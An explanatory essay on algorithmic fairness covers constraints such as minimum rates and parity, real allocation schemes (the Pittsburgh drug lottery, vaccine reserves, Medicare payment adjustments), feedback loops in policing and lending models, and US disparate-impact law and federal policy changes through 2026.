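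Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a floor for every group, which they call a minimum rate constraint. For missed illness, it would be

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) ≥ r for every group a

Under this rule, a model does no better by lowering anyone's rate. In a test on census income data, applying the rule raised women's rate of favourable predictions to the men's level without changing the predictions for men. Accuracy was lower than with the usual method of reaching parity. The researchers leave the choice of r to the people affected, because mathematics can't determine what rate of missed cancers is tolerable.

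### The case for keeping a constraint

Some people defend constraints as ends in themselves. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that someone could think it wrong, for example, to base a medical decision on race, even if ignoring race leads to worse screening. They ask only that people who hold this view acknowledge the worse screening that results. In the paper's data, leaving race and ethnicity out of the model would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who would be expected to benefit from it.

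Levelling down can sometimes be defended too. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of college sport, where men's teams have long had far more money than a college could afford to give every team, so women's teams can catch up only if the best-funded men's teams get less. Levelling down can also put pressure on people with the power to change a rule. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. Developers could similarly hold back a model that works well only for the largest group of customers until it works well for the others too.

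A more practical defence is that the consequences may be hard to measure. The diabetes case is persuasive because the survey behind it gave everyone a blood test. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses alone underestimated risk in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Most hospitals have only diagnoses, so with the same 1.5% threshold they would miss many of the patients they most needed to find.

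Suppose care helps the two groups equally, but the hospital's records understate the benefit to group b, so the hospital uses the figure of 0.8 to allocate its 100 places. The resulting split of 70 and 30 prevents 85.5 admissions, while an equal split would prevent 87.5. If the records are right, the equal split prevents 77.5 instead of 79.5. Because the possible gain and loss from parity are both two admissions, a hospital that cares only about the total should choose parity if it thinks the records are more likely than not to be wrong in this way. In Blum and Stangl's theorem, too, a constraint compensates for an error nobody has measured.

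Constraints are also easier to check. An outsider can count the places each group received, but would need to know the benefit of every place to tell whether the hospital had applied a weight of 1.36. A hospital that chooses its own λ can also set it close to zero.

If the risks are well measured, parity is hard to defend for a test that anyone can have. When places are scarce and the records may be unreliable, a floor for the disadvantaged group looks safer than parity or a weight. It protects the group if the records understate its need, and it doesn't require the hospital to leave places empty.

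### Questioning the institution's own goal

Kasy and Abebe raise a different objection, that most fairness constraints take the institution's goal for granted. Suppose an employer can predict each applicant's productivity perfectly and hires everyone who would be profitable. The employer then satisfies predictive parity, the requirement that the people selected from each group turn out equally well on average, even if it hires far fewer people from one group, and regardless of why that group is less productive. Kasy gives the example of a company whose algorithm passes over two Black employees for promotion because it predicts that they will have children or older relatives to care for. By the usual definitions, the algorithm is unbiased if these predictions help the company maximise profit.

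Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not refer to the company's goal, but Kasy points out that equal treatment is not the same as equal welfare. If one group starts with one unit less welfare and the treatment adds one unit for each recipient, treating both groups at the same rate leaves the gap unchanged. Demographic parity also doesn't account for inequality within each group.

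Kasy and Abebe tested the difference between fairness and equality on the COMPAS records of Black and white defendants. They compared the real scores with two hypothetical sets, one that lowers every Black defendant's score by a point and raises every white defendant's by a point, and one that predicts reoffending perfectly. For each set, they estimated how the scores would affect time in jail.

| Scores | High scorers who reoffended, Black | High scorers who reoffended, white | Average days in jail, Black | Average days in jail, white | Gap in days |
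|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% | 55% | 49.1 | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Real | 64% | 60% | 53.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 100% | 65.9 | 42.9 | 23.0 |

Predictive parity improves with each row, but the racial gap in jail time is almost twice as large under the real scores as under the adjusted ones, and perfect prediction hardly reduces it. A court aiming for predictive parity would therefore prefer the scores that leave the wider gap.

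The adjusted scores are less attractive than the last column suggests. They cut the gap by 11.3 days compared with the real scores, but 7.4 of those days come from keeping white defendants in jail for longer. Average jail time for all defendants hardly changes. This is mostly levelling down, so a court that wanted to reduce inequality by jailing Black defendants less would need to specify that. The estimates also depend on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded features but different scores do not differ in other ways that affect their time in jail.

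### A weighted lottery for a scarce drug

The clearest results from an equity term used in practice come from a lottery in Pennsylvania, described in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023). In December 2021, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center learned that it would receive 450 doses of a drug that protects people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. It entered the 10,834 patients with the weakest immune systems in a draw. State guidelines did not allow it to consider race directly, so it gave a second entry to patients in neighbourhoods that scored at least 80 out of 100 on the Area Deprivation Index.

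| Group | Share of eligible patients | Share of patients offered the drug | Share of patients who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of deprived neighbourhoods | 16.6% | 29.1% | 28.8% |
| Black patients | 7.1% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| White patients | 90.7% | 89.3% | 94.4% |

The lottery reached the neighbourhoods it targeted. It also offered the drug to 41 Black patients, compared with about 32 in a simulated lottery without weights. But only three of the 41 received it, compared with 118 of the 402 white patients who were offered it. Black patients' share of the doses was smaller than their share of the eligible population.

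This happened even though the health system had tried to remove barriers as well as change the odds. It opened 22 centres to give the drug, arranged transport in some areas, offered some patients injections at home, and had staff phone winners with a plain explanation. Across all groups, 40% of winners declined the drug and 19% never answered the calls. Three recipients are too few to estimate a precise rate for Black patients, but the difference from white patients is large, and a formula that counted only offers would have rated the lottery a success despite it.

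The second entry was also a weak way to reach Black patients, because only 44.6% of eligible Black patients lived in a deprived neighbourhood, and most residents of these neighbourhoods were white. To double the Black share of offers from 7% to 14%, the health system would have had to give each resident about ten entries. If only residents of deprived neighbourhoods had been entered, the Black share would still have been 19%.

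The health system repeated the lottery about every two weeks as new doses arrived, and eventually offered the drug to everyone in the original group. It ended the lottery on 23 February 2022, when supplies had improved. The drug's emergency authorisation ended in January 2023.

### Correcting intensive-care scores

Hospitals also had to plan for a shortage of ventilators. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Critical Care in Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for such shortages, has two main goals, to save lives and to promote equitable access. It assigns allocation decisions to a separate triage team so that doctors do not have to ration care for their own patients.

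The two goals conflict when a team ranks patients by how likely they are to survive. If poor housing and missed care have made someone sicker, a survival score moves that person down the list. Douglas White, who helped design the drug lottery, and the physician Bernard Lo proposed correcting for this by improving the scores of patients from deprived neighbourhoods.

*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* reports scores for 498 intensive-care patients during the pandemic, based on the severity of their acute and long-term illness. Black patients were significantly more likely than others to fall into the lowest priority group (15.2% versus 8.1%, according to the trade publication OR Manager), which is a reason someone might want such a correction. Yet patients from socially vulnerable areas did not score significantly differently from everyone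 else. If that holds elsewhere, an adjustment based on address would correct for a difference between areas that the scores do not show, and would leave out Black patients who live in better-off areas. However, a sample of 498 could easily have missed a modest difference between areas.

In a simulated ventilator shortage, the scores led to significantly more excess deaths among Black patients at some cutoffs but not at others. Choosing patients at random caused more deaths overall. Correcting the scores would fall between these two approaches, and the number of additional deaths would depend on the size of the correction. The proposal is still a plan for future emergencies, and no data from real patients show whether it would help Black patients as intended.

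### Reserving doses for disadvantaged areas

A percentage alone does not define a reserve, even though a reserve sounds simpler than a weight. *Breaking Barriers* describes how Massachusetts told hospitals to ration antibody treatments early in the pandemic. If too many patients qualified, hospitals were to hold a lottery and set aside 20% of the doses for people from socially vulnerable areas.

Suppose a hospital has 100 doses and 1,000 eligible patients, 200 of whom live in such areas. An ordinary lottery would give them 20 doses on average. If every winner from a vulnerable area counts towards the reserve, the reserve matters only when the draw happens to go against them, and their average rises to about 21.5. If the hospital instead draws 20 winners from the vulnerable areas and then enters the remaining 180 residents in the main lottery, they get

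20 + 80 × 180/980 ≈ 35 doses

Both hospitals could say that they had set aside 20% of their doses.

California used a much larger reserve for vaccines. In March 2021 it began setting aside 40% of its doses for the quarter of its zip codes with the poorest living conditions. Reserving doses for an area does not ensure that its residents get them. Earlier that year, people from wealthier districts had used access codes meant for Black and Latino communities to book appointments. The reserve became unnecessary once vaccines were plentiful, but outsiders could take reserved places for any scarce treatment. To know whether a reserve reached a racial group, a state has to record recipients' race as well as where it sent the doses.

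### Adjusting what Medicare pays

Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people, has tried putting an equity term into its payments. In a programme called ACO REACH, groups of doctors and hospitals receive a spending target for their patients and can share in the savings if they spend less. The targets depend partly on past spending, so a group whose patients have had too little care starts with a low target. This is the same problem as with the cost label.

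From 2023, Medicare raised the target by $30 a month for each patient in the most disadvantaged tenth and lowered it by $6 for each patient in the less disadvantaged half. It ranked patients by the deprivation of their neighbourhood and by whether they also qualified for Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. The programme that makes these adjustments is due to end on 31 December 2026.

The largest adjustment is $360 a year, about a fifth of the $1,801 spending gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found between equally sick Black and white patients. The comparison is rough because the two populations differ, and the full $360 applies only to patients in the most disadvantaged tenth. The money goes to the organisation, not the patient, so it helps Black patients only if the organisation spends it on the appointments and treatment they have been missing.

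## Modelling how decisions feed back into inequality

A model with an equity term still covers only one round of decisions, so it leaves out the persistence that Young described. To represent it, a designer has to add three things to the model:

- a state, meaning a quantity that carries over from one round to the next, such as a district's crime records or a borrower's credit score
- a rule for how decisions change the state
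- a time horizon, meaning the number of rounds over which to judge the results

The rule has the general form

state in the next round = g(state in this round, decision in this round)

### A patrol that follows its own records

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records list 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other because officers used to patrol the first more heavily. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, where it logs one crime. After 100 days the records list 160 and 40, so the first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%. After 1,000 days it is 96%.

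A feedback loop is a process in which an algorithm's decisions change the data from which it later learns. Suppose an algorithm sends a patrol to whichever of two districts has more recorded crime. The patrol finds a crime there, which is added to the records. It would have found one in the other district too, but no patrol went there. An audit of any single day would find nothing wrong, because the patrol followed the records and found a crime.

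*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a less rigid version as an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for one district and black for the other. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour. If the districts start with 60 and 40 recorded crimes, the first has a 60% chance of getting the officer on the first day.

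If crime rates are equal, the first district's long-run share of patrols is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting records. If those records are 60 and 40, the share averages 60% and falls between 50% and 70% about 95 times in 100. Collecting more data does not bring the share back to 50%.

If crime rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol, even if the rates are as close as 10% and 11%. But with 50 records from each district and one visit a day, that difference alone would take more than 180 years to raise the higher-crime district's share to 60%. When crime rates are similar, the more realistic danger is that an old imbalance never goes away.

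The drift is faster when crime rates differ more and the system deletes old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each old record a 1% chance of being deleted each round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model came to send all the officers to the first district, which had only 56.7% of the crime.

### Correcting for where the police looked

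The researchers' remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover, and to discard more of them in the district that officers visit more often. If p is the first district's share of patrols, the police discard a proportion p of its discoveries and 1 − p of the other district's. With crime rates λ₁ and λ₂, the expected number of new records per day is

first district: p × λ₁ × (1 − p)

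second district: (1 − p) × λ₂ × p

The expected numbers of new records from the two districts both contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of days officers spend in one of them, so new records accumulate in proportion to the crime rates. Suppose officers spend 60 days in one district and 40 in the other, and find one crime a day in each. The police keep 40% of the 60 records from the first district and 60% of the 40 from the second, which is 24 from each.

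Ensign and colleagues also applied this filter to the data going into PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used. In their simulations, PredPol's predictions then stayed near the true shares of crime but remained noisy.

The remedy works only if officers sometimes visit both districts. In the opening example p is 1, so the police would discard every new record and the totals would stay at 60 and 40. The remedy also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they log twice as many crimes per visit in one district because they stop more people there, that district will get two thirds of the patrols even after the records are corrected. This is the same problem as using arrests as a label, and changing the patrol schedule does not solve it.

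Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the patrol went, so they weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. If the police gave reports and their own discoveries equal weight, the formula in the paper implies that the busier Oakland district would get about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, even if residents reported crime accurately.

### When loans change the borrowers

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. A loan can change the borrower. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a disadvantaged group's credit scores after a bank lends under a fairness constraint. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

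75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

This is positive when ρ is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even only when ρ is 80%. Borrowers with a ρ between these two figures gain from a loan on average, but the bank loses money on them.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

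| Members who get a loan | Average change in the group's scores |
|---|---|
| 20 (the most profitable number) | +10.5 |
| 50 | +16.1 |
| 65 | +10.5 |
| 93 | 0 |
| 100 | −2.6 |

The group's average score rises if fewer than 93 members get a loan, stays the same at 93, and falls if more do. A constraint raises the average more than profit-seeking alone only if it leads to between 20 and 65 loans. At 80 loans the average still rises, but by less than it would without a constraint.

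Demographic parity can push lending past either limit. The bank chooses the single lending rate for both groups that earns it the most, and if the disadvantaged group is small, that rate will be close to the one it would choose for the larger group alone. If that rate is 95%, the smaller group will get many loans that its members cannot repay.

The equal opportunity constraint can also raise, maintain or lower the group's scores. It can lead to fewer loans for the group than profit-seeking would. This can happen when inequality within the group is high, so that a profit-seeking bank approves few of its members but a larger share of its likely repayers than of the other group's. Liu and colleagues found no general rule about which constraint is better.

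In their model, a bank that simply maximises profit never lowers the group's average score, because the bank has more to lose from a default than the borrower does. The result would not apply to a lender that profits from late fees or seized collateral.

The researchers applied the model to the American credit scores from 2003 that Hardt and his co-authors had used. When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, while the equal opportunity constraint and profit-seeking did not. When a default lost ten times as much, neither constraint lowered it. The researchers assumed the gains from repayment and the penalties for default.

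If the bank's records understate how reliable the group is, constraints help more often. Suppose the bank estimates that the 50 riskiest members each have a 50% chance of repaying, but the true chance is 70%. Lending to all 100 would then raise the average score by about 20 points, although the bank's figures predict a fall. As in Blum and Stangl's theorem, distorted records are a reason to use a constraint.

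Liu and colleagues also propose dropping the constraint and writing the later outcome into the objective:

maximise the average change in the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to the bank's profit falling by no more than δ

In the example, the best choice is to make 50 loans, which would cut the bank's profit on this group by three quarters. Whether the bank can make that choice depends on δ and on how well it can predict how a loan will affect people.

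*The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) notes that the model treats a credit score as a measure of financial well-being. The model also assumes that being refused a loan has no effect on the applicant's score, which may be wrong for someone who then cannot buy a car to get to work. It covers only one round of lending decisions, because over longer periods changes in the wider economy could matter more than the bank's choices.

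### When a fairer rule also costs the lender less

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied when the trade-off designers usually expect between fairness and the institution's interests disappears after people have responded to the decisions.

Suppose a lender earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. Lending to an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying loses 0.05 on average. But if repaying raises the applicant's chance of repaying the next loan to 85%, that loan would earn 0.25 on average. The applicant has a 79% chance of reaching it, so it adds about 0.20 to the expected value of making the first loan. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing more. Making the first loan therefore earns about 0.15 on average across both applications,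 while refusing both earns nothing.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a lender puts some weight on helping whichever group fares worst, and repaying a loan makes people at the break-even point more likely to repay again. Then giving fairness no weight, or very little, is never the best choice, because some fairer rule will cost the lender no more in the next round, treat the worst-off group at least as well, and be strictly better on one of the two. The theorem leaves out what the lender lost on the first loans, but in the example the lender is better off even when we include that loss.

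The result is weaker if fairness means closing the gap between groups, because a lender can do that partly by refusing members of the better-off group. The result then holds only if the gain from the disadvantaged group exceeds the loss from the better-off group, and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the better-off group.

The paper also warns that a lender's results can improve because people are doing worse. Suppose a lender counts each refusal of someone who would have repaid as an error. If it refuses 100 people who each have a 79% chance of repaying, it makes 79 errors on average. If defaults on earlier loans have lowered their chance to 50%, it makes only 50, so the lender has become more accurate because its earlier loans did damage. Fairness measures that count only refusals of qualified people have the same flaw, since they can improve when refusals make people less qualified.

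Other researchers have recently tried to learn good policies over many rounds. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, imposing a constraint in each round may fail to produce fairness over the whole period. In 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed a loss function that lets repeated retraining reduce unfairness. Methods that plan ahead require either knowledge of how decisions affect people or experiments on them, and few people would accept an experiment such as granting bail at random, even though a court could learn a lot from it.

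### Making the institution part of the model

In the lending models, borrowers change but the bank's products stay the same. A designer who thinks the institution should change needs a variable for what it provides. *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which the American government can pay for a calculus teacher at each of 25 of New York City's 345 high schools, to get more students to take college entrance exams.

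Let zᵢ be 1 if school i gets a teacher, and let Yᵢ be the percentage of its students who take an exam. The model chooses the schools that

maximise the sum of expected Yᵢ, subject to Σ zᵢ ≤ 25

with a further condition for every school and every alternative racial make-up:

expected Yᵢ with the school's actual racial make-up − expected Yᵢ with the alternative make-up < τ

This condition caps how much a school may benefit because of its students' race. The model also assumes that a new teacher can help students at nearby schools, who could travel to the class. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* calls this assumption stylised.

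Without the cap, 23 of the 25 teachers went to majority-white schools. With a strict cap, majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools received teachers. As the researchers relaxed the cap, more teachers went to majority-white schools.

An earlier version of the work, *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018), uses a housing subsidy to show why maximising total benefit can favour a privileged group. In its example, moving to a district with better transport adds $150,000 to a white person's income over ten years, but only $100,000 to a minority person's because of discrimination. If only one subsidy is available, maximising total income means giving it to the white person. Any cap below $50,000, the difference between the two gains, rules that out.

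If the subsidy added the same amount to everyone's income, giving it to one group could not reduce the part of the gap that race causes. Kusner and colleagues observe that no algorithm can fix this, because the available interventions are the wrong ones. Somebody has to design a better intervention, as the hospital had to think of offering transport.

The school model optimises exam-taking, not racial equality, and the cap does not guarantee that the gap between schools will shrink. The model estimates the effect of a calculus class from past data, so it may attribute to the class exams that ambitious students would have taken anyway. It also relies on estimates of what would happen if a school's students were all of another race, which raises the earlier doubts about treating race as a separate cause.

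The model also has no state that carries over. To study persistence, a designer would have to add, for example, how this year's exam results affect which families and teachers the school attracts next year. The state could also cover more than the people or schools that receive a decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a route planner that improves traffic across a city but takes customers away from the shops in one neighbourhood.

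### Drawing the loops that the data omit

Often nobody has recorded the quantities that perpetuate disadvantage. A hospital's database, for example, does not contain a patient's memory of how doctors treated a relative. Community-based system dynamics tries to find such quantities by asking people who live or work with the problem to help build the model.

Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, used it to study algorithms that help diagnose illness. The project grew out of a workshop for 70 people at a conference called Data for Black Lives. Between September 2019 and January 2020, three organisers held four video calls with people who worked in fields such as education, public health and environmental justice. They went through these steps:

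1. Choose the outcome to follow over time. The organisers suggested the algorithm's accuracy. The participants changed this to the share of ill people who get effective treatment.
2. Draw a causal loop diagram, in which arrows show what increases or decreases what. In a reinforcing loop a change feeds itself, while in a balancing loop it works against itself.
3. Turn the diagram into stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows, which fill or drain them. People waiting for treatment are a stock, and people starting treatment each year are a flow.
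4. Give each group its own starting values and rates, using published data where they exist.
5. Simulate different policies, show the participants the results and revise the model.

In one reinforcing loop, people who trusted doctors sought care, and successful treatment made them trust doctors more. A balancing loop limited this effect, because more screening also meant more missed illnesses, which led to deaths that reduced trust.

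Trust depended on what people remembered. Participants thought that bad experiences stay with people longer than good ones, so the model gave people twice as long to forget a death as to forget a success:

memory next year = memory this year + new experiences − memory this year / years to forget

Suppose a community has ten successful treatments and five deaths a year, and people take five years to forget a success and ten to forget a death. Remembered successes and remembered deaths both settle at 50, so they weigh equally even though successes are twice as common. In the model, Black Americans started with more remembered deaths and less trust, to reflect events such as the Tuskegee study. The participants agreed that knowing about such events did not make white Americans trust doctors less.

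The organisers simulated 20 years and introduced each policy in year five. Raising the screening rate by 15% increased the share of Black Americans who got treatment by only about 2%, because neither the algorithm nor access to treatment had improved. A campaign to publicise good experiences had about the same effect over 20 years. Over another 20 years, it did better, raising the share by 5%, because trust kept growing.

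The most useful result is that the simulated algorithm appeared to the hospital to be more accurate for Black patients than for white patients, when it was actually less accurate. Suppose it misses 30 of 100 ill Black patients and 20 of 100 ill white patients, and the hospital learns of a mistake only when a missed patient returns with worse symptoms. If 20% of the missed Black patients and 60% of the missed white patients return, the hospital learns of six mistakes among Black patients and twelve among white patients. It would then calculate that the algorithm finds 92% of illness in Black patients and 87% in white patients, when the true figures are 70% and 80%.

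This error can undermine a policy that sounds fair. In one simulation, the developers collected training data for each group until the algorithm seemed accurate enough for that group, but they slowed data collection too early for Black patients. Results were better when they based this decision on the average apparent accuracy across both groups.

### Whether anyone can validate such a model

The model is hard to check because the available data come from the institutions whose bias it describes. If the model predicts many missed illnesses and the hospital's records show few, either the model is wrong or the hospital failed to detect them. Kuhlberg and colleagues call this a central conundrum of the method, which is partly why they turn to people's experience.

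Participants' experience can suggest a feedback loop that the records leave out, but it cannot establish how strong the loop is. Eight people took part in total, with two to six on each call. They had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, and the estimate that deaths stay in memory twice as long came from their own experiences. The model did not describe a particular disease or match a historical trend, so the 2% figure is not a forecast. The organisers acknowledge that the model's behaviour depends on how they represented trust.

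A hospital can still test parts of the model with new evidence. It could examine a random sample of people, as when choosing a label, but this time from those its algorithm had cleared. In the example above, this would reveal the higher rate of missed illness among Black patients. It could also survey patients to learn whether those who trust doctors less are less likely to return. If they are just as likely to return, the model's link from trust to follow-up is wrong.

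The hospital can run the model with a range of values for numbers that nobody can measure soon. For example, it may not know whether people remember a death for five years or twenty. If publicising good experiences works better than extra screening in both cases, the choice does not depend on that number. If the better option changes, the hospital needs to study how long people remember before it spends money on either.

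## What the law allows designers to encode

A hospital might use information about race to check its scores for racial gaps, to replace the label its algorithm predicts, or to reserve places for Black patients. These three designs carry very different legal risks. In the United States, the risk depends largely on whether race helped decide what happened to an individual. Courts have not ruled on several of these designs, and federal policy has changed sharply since April 2025.

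### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs American employment, covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of race. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group without a good enough reason. The rule on disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*

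The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the government on law, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a racial gap.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
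3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller gap.

Suppose a hiring model recommends 200 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, half the white rate. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so the employer would have to justify using the model. Even after justifying it, the employer could lose the case by refusing to switch to another model that would find equally good employees while recommending 140 Black applicants.

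Disparate impact doctrine is the part of American law that comes closest to addressing institutional racism, because it requires no proof of intent. But it covers much less than structural discrimination. A worker suing an employer has to identify a specific practice of that employer, and the Supreme Court has said that defendants should not be held liable for "racial disparities they did not create".

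The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause also binds governments, but it does not forbid unintended disparate impact. A government that sorts individuals by race has to pass strict scrutiny by showing a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored way of serving it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act applies the same standard to institutions that take federal money, including most hospitals and universities.

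### Sorting the uses of race

Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that many designs that consider race discriminate against nobody and so need no defence as affirmative action. Kim distinguishes between considering race when designing a process and using race to sort individuals. For example, an employer that advertises more widely to attract women and minority applicants gives white men more competition, but a federal appeals court held in *Duffy v. Wolle* that this is not a harm the law recognises.

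Measuring disparities is the legally safest use of racial data. A federal court rejected a challenge to the census question about race because collecting such data is different from using it to decide who gets something.

Kim also considers the choice of label clearly lawful, because it doesn't involve deciding anyone's case by race. One of the article's examples is the health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. Designers can likewise collect more records from a group the data cover poorly, or drop supervisors' ratings that understate Black employees' work. White employees who might have done better under the biased ratings have no right to keep that advantage.

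It is less certain whether designers may use race to train a model that doesn't use race in its decisions. Kim thinks it should cause no legal problem if a designer uses race to discover that irrelevant school hobbies create a gap in hiring scores, and then removes the hobbies. But software can also adjust a model automatically until the gap disappears, and the finished model may favour one group through proxies. A designer who can point to a fault in the data has a stronger defence than one who aimed for a percentage. An equal opportunity constraint would therefore be easier to defend if the hospital had measured how much need its clinics miss.

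Kim defends giving the model each person's race at the time of decision in some cases, mainly where the same fact means different things in different groups. The colorectal cancer model, for example, used race to give a reported family history less weight among Black patients.

Group-specific thresholds are much riskier. Title VII expressly forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or set different cutoffs by race. A prediction based on a résumé may not count as a test, but Kim expects courts to look closely at any design that aims for fixed racial proportions.

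In *Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court let a company reserve half the places on a training course for Black workers, who held 1.83% of its skilled craft jobs but made up 39% of the local workforce. The plan was temporary, and no white worker lost a job because of it. The Court was stricter with a public medical school, and struck down its policy of reserving 16 of the 100 places in a class.

### The case against Kim's view

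The legal scholar Jason Bent argues that an employer who adds a race-aware fairness constraint has probably committed disparate treatment and must defend it under the conditions in *Weber*. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang see a similar danger for governments under the Constitution. They advise designers to measure a public body's own past discrimination and fit the remedy to it. Kim replies that this will seldom work, because few public bodies will gather evidence that exposes them to lawsuits.

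The two sides also differ over causation. The Supreme Court's usual test is to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose a lender approves members of group a who score at least 0.40 and members of group b who score at least 0.35. The lender refuses an applicant from group a who scores 0.37 but would have approved the same applicant as a member of group b.

Kim thinks the right question about a complex model is what would have happened if its designers had ignored race, not whether switching the race input changes the result. The designers might then have built any of many equally accurate models, some of which would also have refused this applicant. Such models do often disagree about individuals. But the argument is more convincing for design choices than for a race input at the time of decision, because a court can run the finished model twice, changing only that input,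 and see whether the result changes.

### After the ruling on college admissions

Kim wrote before the U.S. Supreme Court's *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), which held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by counting race in an applicant's favour. Kim had used earlier admissions cases to show that a racial classification could survive strict scrutiny, and the ruling removed most of that support. But the distinction between designing a process and sorting individuals did not depend on those cases, and the 2023 ruling concerned decisions about individual applicants. It also did not squarely address workplace programmes (lecture description in WBASNY's *The Impact of SFFA on Affirmative Action and DEI Programs*, 2024).

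Any exception for institutional racism is now narrow. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting district case, the U.S. Supreme Court majority repeated that its precedents had identified only two interests strong enough to justify race-based government action: safety in prisons and remedying "specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute". The Court added a third, compliance with a properly interpreted Voting Rights Act, but gave much less weight to present disparities described as effects of "societal discrimination".

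Structural discrimination fits this exception badly, because no single decision accounts for it. Restoring waiting time to Black kidney patients fits better, because a written formula had treated them differently by race. Its defenders would still need to show that the formula had broken the law.

### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order's stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), this liability violates the guarantee of equal treatment because it requires institutions to rebalance outcomes along racial lines.

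Agencies then changed their own rules:

- In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of its funds.
- In June 2026, the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
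- In July 2026, the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the harm is intentional. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, notes that the old standard had mattered most for school discipline, where Black students are more likely to be suspended or expelled.

The Office of Legal Counsel explained the government's reasons most fully in its opinion of 9 June 2026. The opinion's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was disparate treatment. The opinion concludes that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and that disparate impact should be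 used only to expose practices that are probably intentional discrimination.

The opinion would make the second step easy for employers. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. Workers would also need evidence of an alternative that works equally well, including on cost. If the same test applied to the health programme's algorithm, the illness label would seem an equally good alternative for finding sick patients. But a hospital that defined its purpose as controlling costs could call the label less effective, because it captured less of the spending.

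The government is right that a rule against every gap would encourage quotas, but an employer could already keep a test that caused a gap if the test was necessary for the job and no equally effective alternative was available. The dispute is over how good the employer's reason has to be. If any plausible reason is enough, the law will fail to prohibit most institutional racism, since ordinary rules usually have plausible reasons.

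Critics dispute both the legal reasoning and its effects. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* accuses the president of misunderstanding the law. It also objects that the 2025 order pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing settlements. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, called the 2026 opinion a risk to employers.

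The DOJ opinion does not change Title VII, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026). An employer that stops testing its model for racial gaps could therefore still lose in court. But the opinion complicates the decision to keep testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

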